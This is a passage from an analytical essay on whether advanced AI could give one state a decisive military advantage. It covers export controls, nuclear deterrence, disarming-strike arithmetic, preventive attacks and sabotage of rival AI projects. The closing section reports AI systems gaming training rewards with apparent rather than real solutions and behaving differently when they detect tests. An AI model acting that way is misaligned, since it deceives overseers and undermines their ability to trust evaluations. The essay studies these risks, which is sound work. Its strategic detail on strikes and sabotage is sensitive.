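| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people for years, with up to $1 billion |

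*AI 2027* puts its fictional leading American company at security level 2 in early 2026, working towards level 3. Anthropic's standard, which it first applied to a model in 2025, was roughly level 3. It was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that targeted the company specifically. RAND thought in 2024 that no laboratory could reach level 5 without years of work and help from national security agencies. These judgements are uncertain, partly because a company may not know that someone has already stolen from it.

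A state that believed the first superintelligence would decide everything would make stealing it a top priority. The relevant standard for the decisive advantage argument is therefore level 5, and laboratories appear to be well short of it.

A state that stole the weights of the leader's model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run about a tenth as many copies, so the theft would remove the gap in quality but leave the leader with more automated researchers. The state would also have to learn how to train the next model, which may depend on data, code and experience that the weights do not contain.

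### What widens the gap

Since 2022, the United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China. Some Chinese developers got around this by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for such rentals above roughly 750 H100s.

Under this threshold, a Chinese company could still train a modest model abroad without a licence, but not one on the scale of GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 750 of them would take more than five months to train the Moonshot model and about seven years to train GPT-5.

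Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, a source told Reuters. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.ai and DeepSeek may suffer less because they have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the pressure could leave China less vulnerable to foreign controls later.

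Chinese models had improved greatly before the new rule, despite years of export controls. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence took this as a reason to doubt that American supremacy could last. But Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad during that time, so the improvement is weak evidence of what they can do without them. Evidence of the rule's effect is also weak so far, because it comes mostly from unnamed people predicting delays. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences.

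Secrecy also widens the gap in ways that public benchmarks cannot fully measure. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose American laboratories wait three months on average and Chinese ones wait one month. A gap of seven months between public models would then be a gap of nine months between the models each side has. If both waited equally long, the public figure would be right. Outsiders do not know the true delays, and the delays could grow if a company found that its best model was worth more for internal research than as a product.

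### Access to the strongest models

In 2026, American companies initially limited access to their strongest models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, to selected users. What a government can do with AI therefore depends partly on its relations with a few American companies.

The American and British governments have privileged access to American closed models for testing. Britain's UK AISI has measured the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, and both it and America's CAISI have tested closed models with safeguards switched off to find out the most they can do. A government without such access has to rely on published results or wait until an open model reaches a similar level.

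A state gains much less from permission to test a model than from the power to use it. British evaluators can warn banks and hospitals about an attack before criminals can carry it out. But if Britain built its defences around an American model, it would risk losing access, as the temporary US export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed.

Governments have responded with warnings and requests for information. In April, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away rather than years, according to Axios. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that financial regulators wanted more information about frontier AI. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed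 models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

Open models partly make up for unequal access. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. In October, Epoch AI reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A country several months behind in AI can therefore still do serious damage to one that is slow to repair its software.

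### Could a lead of months be decisive?

At the recent pace of progress, a lead of four to eight months is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference matters to a company choosing a model, but it is very unlikely to let one state dominate another.

Such a lead could matter far more in a fast takeoff. In the earlier worked example, a state with an eight-month lead has software about 2.5 times as capable as its rival's at the present pace, and about 40 times as capable once both states have automated AI research. Even a 40-fold advantage would be decisive only if better software could defeat a rival before new factories and weapons were ready, and if the leader kept its methods secret. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

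A fast takeoff would also change how followers catch up. They could not distil a model that the leader never released, and what departing employees knew would be out of date within weeks. Stealing the model's weights would still help a rival that had the chips to run them. If the leader's software doubled in capability every month and a half, a rival that had stolen the weights two months earlier would be only about 2.5 times behind.

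## Could strong AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for the decisive advantage argument, because a state has not dominated a rival that can still destroy its cities. China and Russia, the main rivals of the United States, both have them. Even if AI let the United States defeat every army in the world, its advantage would fall short of Bostrom's definition if those two arsenals remained intact. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, writing in Lawfare, point out that if AGI let one nuclear power disable all the other arsenals, that power could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. They think AGI might make it possible to disable them, but in the copy of the article at LawAI they say they "remain unsure".

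James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that deterrence would survive. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appeared in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume produced with RAND. He compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

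Fearon's example is North Korea. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, even the kind of industrial explosion Binder forecasts would not let the leading state conquer a country like that.

Deterrence protects only what a government would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. A threat to start a nuclear war over lost export markets, or over another country's mines on the Moon, is much less believable than a threat to retaliate against an invasion. Most states also have no nuclear weapons, although some have allies that do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn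 it. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

### What protects the power to retaliate

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It depends more on how many of the state's weapons would survive than on how many it has. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks that can move between hiding places. Command systems connect these forces to the government. They include the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the bunkers where leaders decide what to do, and the radio links that carry their orders.

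Missile silos are the easiest targets to find because they never move. But an attacker needs an almost direct hit to destroy each one, and the defender may launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive by hiding, so an attacker would most need AI to find them.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. The best-known reply is *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House. It first appeared in *Foreign Affairs* as "The end of mutual assured destruction?". Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold, mainly because an attacker would have to solve several very hard problems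 at once while its rival tried to make each one harder.

### Finding submarines

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest submarines in service today. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this possibility a "transparent ocean". AI could combine faint readings from sonar, from detectors that measure a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that scan the surface for a submarine's wake. Several readings together might be convincing even if none would be alone.

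Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, and sound bends and scatters as it travels. The search area is tens of millions of square miles. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI can extract more information from weak data, but only if a sensor has picked up some signal from the submarine.

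Glimpsing a submarine is also not enough, because the attacker has to know where it is when the weapon arrives. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by the blogger Govind Pimpale, is the strongest recent case against the sceptics. Pimpale concedes that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to follow them. Today's drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. AI could make them better at operating alone, but a fleet large enough to watch the oceans would be hard to hide.

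The defender can jam sensors, play recorded submarine noise from decoys, or keep its submarines close to home, where its own forces can protect them. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

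### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has five missile submarines at sea and an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

P = p⁵

With p at 90 percent, the attacker destroys all five only 59 percent of the time. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all five, it needs a success rate of about 99.8 percent against each. More targets make the requirement harsher still:

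| Chance of destroying each target | All of 5 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 98% |

The number of hidden targets depends on when the attack comes. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most of a country's missiles, bombers and trucks sit at known bases, and only a handful of submarines are in unknown positions. An attacker would therefore do best to strike without warning. In a crisis, the trucks disperse and the attacker has more hidden targets to find, as in the right-hand columns of the table.

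Independence is a strong assumption, because the attacker uses the same sensors and software against every submarine and one mistake could affect them all. In the extreme case, the strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying all five and a 10 percent chance of missing all five. The chance of complete success is higher than the 59 percent under independence, but failure is much worse because all five submarines survive. That outcome is almost impossible if the results are independent.

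The attacker also needs to know its success rate. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent will usually pass several hundred tests in a row. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that, the attacker would need about 1,500 realistic tests without a failure. A navy can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime, but not sinking them. Simulations can fill some of the gap, though they may leave out a tactic the defender is saving for a real war.

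Some strategists do not think an attack has to destroy every one of a rival's weapons. Those who favour "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On that view, a state that could destroy 95 percent of a rival's weapons could make much more credible threats. Most academic specialists reply that the few surviving weapons would still do unbearable harm.

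Neither view fully supports Bostrom's claim. A state that expected to lose two cities would have an advantage in the auction Fearon describes, especially against a rival that expected to lose everything, but it would still have a strong reason to compromise.

### Tracking mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding truck-mounted missile launchers than submarines. American satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts already produce more data than human analysts can read, and China displays some of its launchers at parades in Beijing, which provides pictures for training. Winter-Levy calls finding things in such data a proven use of AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI might be able to locate all of a rival's mobile launchers.

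A mobile launcher can move after it is last sighted. If it can drive up to 10 miles before the attacking warhead lands, it could be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square miles, although roads and terrain would rule out much of that area. Doubling its speed would quadruple the area. Clouds and darkness have also helped hide launchers, but Pimpale points out that a large group of radar satellites could watch them in any weather, day or night.

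Many of the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang nets over roads, park in tunnels and build decoys that look and move like launchers. It could also use its own AI to plan more convincing deceptions and, in a war, attack the satellites. A state that is behind in AI can therefore still make its launchers much harder for the leader to find, since measures such as nets don't depend on having the better AI.

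Aschenbrenner also suggests that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sneak into a country, find its nuclear forces and sabotage them. Drones already nearby would not have to guess where a missile truck had gone. But a machine that small carries little energy, so something larger would have to bring it close, and the swarm would have to stay unnoticed at hundreds of guarded sites until it attacked. A defender that discovered one drone early could start looking for the rest.

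### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A state with good missile defence would not need to destroy all of its rival's weapons in a first strike. American defences would probably work against a single long-range missile but not against a large attack. They would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, predict the paths of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

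Even one missed submarine would severely test the defence. Winter-Levy says each can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a surviving submarine fired 100 and the defence had a 95 percent chance of stopping each, five would get through on average. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 100, the defence would need about a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each.

A state with strong AI could fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor hits four times out of five, six fired at the same warhead would all miss only about once in 16,000 attempts, so 600 interceptors would probably be enough for 100 warheads. If each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defender could not distinguish from it, the number would rise to 6,600. Robot factories might supply that many, and Aschenbrenner imagines them making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But a decoy that fools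 one interceptor will probably fool the next five as well, so adding interceptors would not fix a weakness they all share.

Pimpale thinks cost has always been the real obstacle to missile defense. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add missiles faster than the defender can add interceptors. If AI did most of the design, engineering and paperwork, the leading state might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, making it cheaper to stop a missile than to build one. He expects AI to make such projects realistic by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

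His own figures do not quite support this. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but getting from $10 million to $100,000 takes a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring an interceptor down to the cost of the missile. He also examines the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where direct production costs make up 31 to 51 percent of spending. If research, design and administration became free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that is possible, since production also involves engineers and overpriced components, but the full reduction is a large further assumption.

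Defenders of the status quo could also answer perfect missile defence by delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle weapons into its rival's territory in advance. A shield would have to stop every means of delivery, including ones its builders had not planned for.

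### Disabling command and control

A rival's submarines and launchers would be useless if nobody could order them to fire. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, but also the hardest to judge, because outsiders know so little about the networks. Recent models have become good at breaking into ordinary software, which makes this claim more credible than it was a few years ago. Breaking into an isolated military network that the attacker has never seen is still much harder than breaking into a web browser.

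The American system consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some Chinese, Russian and American bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, so locating them more precisely would not help an attacker much. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the networks for a long time, which would give the defender more chances to notice. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real target without seeming to begin a nuclear war.

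Success might also be temporary. Fearon notes that a state could repair its disabled communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the state's weapons or overthrow its government before the repairs were finished. Cyberattacks are therefore more useful for gaining time for the rest of a first strike than for replacing it.

States can keep critical equipment off the internet, as they already do to some extent, and use several networks that run on different software. They can also arrange to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

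A government that fears hackers might let junior officers launch missiles or allow itself less time to check a warning. These arrangements make retaliation more certain but also make accidents more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

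### Would rivals have time to respond?

Most of the countermeasures take time. A state might hang nets over roads in weeks, but a new class of submarine takes many years. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, there will be a dangerous period in which the leader could strike while its rival's defences are out of date.

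A state leading in AI could improve the software that analyzes its existing satellite images and sonar recordings without its rivals noticing. Filling the oceans with drones or putting tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit would be slower and would give rivals months or years of warning. The fastest route to a disarming strike therefore depends on what today's sensors can detect.

Secrecy would also have limits as a strategy. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the leader's armed forces would still have to adopt the new system and rehearse thousands of steps without provoking an attack. Even after a very fast takeoff, these preparations could take long enough for a follower with comparable sensors and slightly worse AI to find and fix its own weak points.

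Predictions that technology will end mutual deterrence are older than the current AI debate. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. The fact that nobody has attempted a disarming strike since does not show they were wrong. A government might be able to carry out such a strike and choose not to, or its rivals might not realise how vulnerable they were.

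Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could weaken one reason not to strike first, which is the number of people the strike would kill. They can destroy a silo with a much smaller explosion, and he suggests that a future first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. His estimate applies only if the strike works. A president would also have to consider how many Americans would die if it failed.

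### Inventions nobody can foresee

These obstacles all apply to methods people have already thought of. Aschenbrenner argues that a superintelligence might find new ones, such as a way of "remotely deactivating all the nukes". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems. Experts have misjudged what was possible before. As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read his remarks the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

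Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If the defender disconnects its command network, the AI supposedly brainwashes the officers who run it, and if the defender smuggles bombs past the missile shield, the AI supposedly finds them all. Fearon says that if we grant AI any power that physics allows, there is little left to discuss. Racing to build such a machine would not make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

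Fearon thinks some limits would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot know the choice until the order goes out. He makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which he considers fanciful but which would defeat almost any precaution.

No experiment can refute the claim that superintelligence will find some way to disarm a nuclear power, because if one method fails, supporters can suggest that a smarter machine would find another. But parts of the claim are testable. A navy could give each new generation of AI the same set of secret sonar recordings and see whether the error rate keeps falling or levels off. A government could let AI systems attack a copy of its command network. If they repeatedly succeeded in ways that its experts had ruled out, the claim would become much more credible. Most of these results would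 be secret, so they might not improve public debate.

Unforeseen inventions could also help the defender. A follower whose AI was only slightly behind might find new ways to hide or deliver its weapons, and the leader would have to defeat all of them, because any one that worked would preserve deterrence. The possibility of a wonder weapon is a good reason not to treat deterrence as permanent, but not a reason to think the leader would find one before its rival found a way to counter it.

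The leader would also have to believe that the weapon would work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines an official telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president might believe this of a system that had been right about everything else for years, even though none of its earlier successes would have involved a nuclear power trying to deceive it about what that power most needed to hide.

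### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet test of August 1949. Shortly before that, American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test.

The monopoly brought some benefits. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much, and it probably made it easier for the United States to bring most of its troops home while promising to protect Western Europe. But it did not make the Soviet Union withdraw from Eastern Europe or accept the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded with an airlift. The monopoly also failed to prevent the Soviet bomb, which spies inside the American programme helped speed up.

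Bostrom attributes American restraint to human caution, which a superintelligent machine might not share. Winter-Levy likewise says that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a first strike, wanted no new war and did not want to look like the aggressor. But he concludes that a technological advantage does not turn into political control as easily as talk of decisive advantage implies. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall, however, that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union at the time.

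Both readings leave open how much the United States could have done. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. Its bombers would have had to fly long distances to reach Soviet cities, and Soviet troops already in central Europe could have advanced west. The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in those years, and if it didn't, its restraint is poor evidence of how a government with one would behave.

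The American nuclear monopoly is better evidence for Wang's view that such monopolies are hard to keep, but the four years it lasted may not be a good guide to AI. A monopoly on software could end sooner. However, if military progress became as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a four-year AI monopoly would be far more dangerous than the American nuclear one was.

Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson. He says the United States used its nuclear lead to build a nonproliferation system, offering other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. He treats this as the precedent for the bargain he proposes over superintelligence. But the timing does not fit well with a single winner. The main treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost two decades after the American monopoly ended. The Soviet Union, which had helped the United States draft it, had thousands of warheads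 by then.

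## What dangers would racing for the advantage add?

Aschenbrenner's bargain with China assumes that the United States gets far ahead without a war, keeps control of what it has built and remains a democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race would put all of this at risk. They grant that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival. They then examine what a race would be like under those conditions.

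In their account, a racing state would have to get past three dangers in turn. Its rivals might attack to stop the project. If they did not, the state might lose control of its AI. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI might become too powerful for the country's democracy to restrain. If the state had a 90 percent chance of getting past each danger it reached, it would have about a 73 percent chance of getting past all three.

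This argument works only against people who accept that strong AI would give a state a decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, can try to stay ahead without triggering most of these dangers, and Katzke and Futerman do not argue against that.

### Why a state that expects to be dominated may attack first

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A government might consider one even if it does not want conquest. Suppose China's leaders concluded that an American project would be able to disable their nuclear forces within a year. The United States could promise not to disable them, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had the ability. China would have a better chance of stopping the project now than later.

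Katzke and Futerman think a government in that position might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. It would be betting that the United States also wanted to avoid an all-out nuclear war and would limit its response. The attack would have to come before the AI was ready, because a decisive advantage would, by definition, leave the government unable to deter the United States.

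A simple calculation shows what such a decision depends on. Let p be the chance that the project leads to domination if nobody interferes, and s the chance that an attack stops it. Let c be the expected cost of the war, as a fraction of the cost of being dominated. Waiting then has an expected cost of p. Attacking has an expected cost of c + (1 − s)p, because the danger remains if the attack fails. Attacking looks better when

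s × p > c

Leaders who put p at 50 percent and s at 60 percent would attack if the expected harm from the war was below 30 percent of the harm from domination. If they thought nuclear retaliation would be exactly as bad as domination, and ignored the war's other harms, they would accept up to a 30 percent chance of retaliation. With p at 10 percent and s at 20 percent, they would accept only a 2 percent chance.

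Every argument that persuades Washington to race for a decisive advantage also gives Beijing reason to raise its estimate of p. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates of racing have given China and Russia cause to worry, for example by talking of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

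- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing for it, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
- It might hide the project. But rivals could monitor its electricity use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But that requires a very close race, in which nobody can spare time for safety.

The reply to the first possibility is too hasty, since a government might race now because it expects its rivals to recognize the threat later. The list also leaves out a rival that understands the threat but is too afraid of American nuclear weapons to attack. The main dispute is whether that fear would be enough to prevent an attack.

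Better security would make the United States' lead safer, but it would also give China a stronger reason to attack. China has less reason to attack if it can keep up by stealing the project's research, but then the United States gains no lasting lead.

There is little evidence of what governments would do. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but players don't face the consequences of a real war. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

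Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, two countries without nuclear weapons. American analysts have also considered pre-emptive strikes. In a CNAS report on how AGI would affect competition with China, Stokes wrote that if China were close to reaching AGI first, the US government should consider strikes on the data centres involved.

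### The Taiwan problem

China could try to slow American AI without attacking the United States. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

American export controls may make this worse. China has less to lose from interrupting the supply of chips it is not allowed to buy. A blockade might also seem less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than missiles fired at Virginia or Texas, so c would be lower in the calculation.

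But s would also be lower. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so a blockade in the last months before superintelligence would probably come too late. A blockade would do the most damage several years earlier, when leaders would be least certain that superintelligence was coming.

### Would leaders really do it?

Rendall and colleagues themselves give several reasons to doubt that a race would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless, such as companies training software. These doubts correspond to a low p, a low s and a high c, respectively.

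During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and they consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Disbelief that AI could give a state such an advantage may also be fading. They quote President Trump as proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official would have reason to take note of this, even though it is a slogan rather than a considered view of superintelligence.

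In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compare three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, so it would not have to guess about p in the calculation. It might also have better weapons and better intelligence about its rival, which would raise s. If so, winning the race would not end the danger of war, because the winner would have a new reason to start one. However, the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to such a war.

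The danger of the race therefore depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter in Perry World House's volume, distinguishes what AI can do from what governments think it can do. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that telling officials how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack.

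### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think similar fears could keep the peace. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, no state tries to build an AI capable of dominating the others, because each expects its rivals to sabotage such a project before it is finished.

Rivals would have reason to stop the project because its owner could use the AI to dominate them, or could lose control of an AI that then threatened everyone. Because of the second danger, they would want to stop a reckless project even if they trusted the government behind it.

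Sabotage could take many forms, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them as an escalation ladder:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
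| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, is already the default, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

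Hendrycks and colleagues still think the arrangement would need upkeep. They say governments should make clear which projects they would sabotage and how, get better at cyberattacks so that they do not have to use bombs, and put large data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give governments leverage to demand inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems that report only whether a project is following the rules. Inspections would help states avoid attacking data centres that merely run chatbots. They intend the standoff to give states time to make such arrangements, not to last for decades.

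One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires much better information. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state has to recognise a dangerous project early and stop it in time.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticises the proposal, and one of the three restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The commentary argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

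Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the credibility objection in their original proposal. They expect hackers and insiders to carry out most of the sabotage, and think bombing is probably unnecessary. A state might also need to disable only one leading project, not every data centre.

But a sabotaged project can recover. Suppose an attack destroyed nine-tenths of a project's chips, and better software could make up for the missing hardware. If the software's efficiency kept doubling every six months, the project would regain its earlier effective computing power in about 20 months, even if it never replaced a chip. Recovery would take longer if the shortage of chips slowed its research, and less time if it had copies of its models elsewhere and could rent new machines. Sabotage would delay such a project, and the saboteur would have to be ready to attack again.

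*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, is more favourable to MAIM on the question of spying. It says that China will probably follow American AI closely and that American projects probably could not hide their technical progress. But it also says that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might therefore report accurately on an American project while their superiors failed to see why it mattered.

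The lack of a clear threshold for attacking is a harder problem, because AI may take over AI research gradually, doing perhaps 30 percent of the work one year and 60 percent the next. A state that attacked at 30 percent would seem to be attacking an ordinary software company, but if it waited until 95 percent, it might have only weeks left to act. Governments could agree on a limit in advance, such as a maximum size for training runs, but preventing a dangerous lead would then depend largely on the agreement and its inspectors, not just on the threat of attack.

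Saboteurs can hide their work because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. But a government that does not know it has been sabotaged will not be deterred, and one whose project fails by accident may blame a rival and retaliate. The threat of sabotage could also encourage states to hide their projects, spread them over more sites and finish them sooner.

Other critics also doubt that the proposal would work as it stands. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the changes MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

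MAIM is more convincing as a forecast of what states would try than as a plan for keeping the peace. Governments already spy on each other and hack each other's networks, so they would plausibly sabotage a threatening AI project in secret. It is much less certain that expecting sabotage would persuade anyone to give up the project.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. This strategy would be useful whether or not a decisive advantage is possible, though it might offer little protection against a rival that had one.

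### Losing control of the winning AI

A state that built strong AI without a war could still lose control of it, meaning that humans could no longer correct or stop it. The AI, rather than the state, would then hold the advantage, and could use it against the state as well as the state's rivals.

AI systems can end up with the wrong goals because of how developers train them. Developers reward behaviour that seems to show a system is doing what they want, but capable systems often find other ways to earn the reward. For example, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's volume that an AI system given a programming problem may not solve it but instead produce something it expects people to accept as a solution. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them, so good behaviour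 in a test is limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

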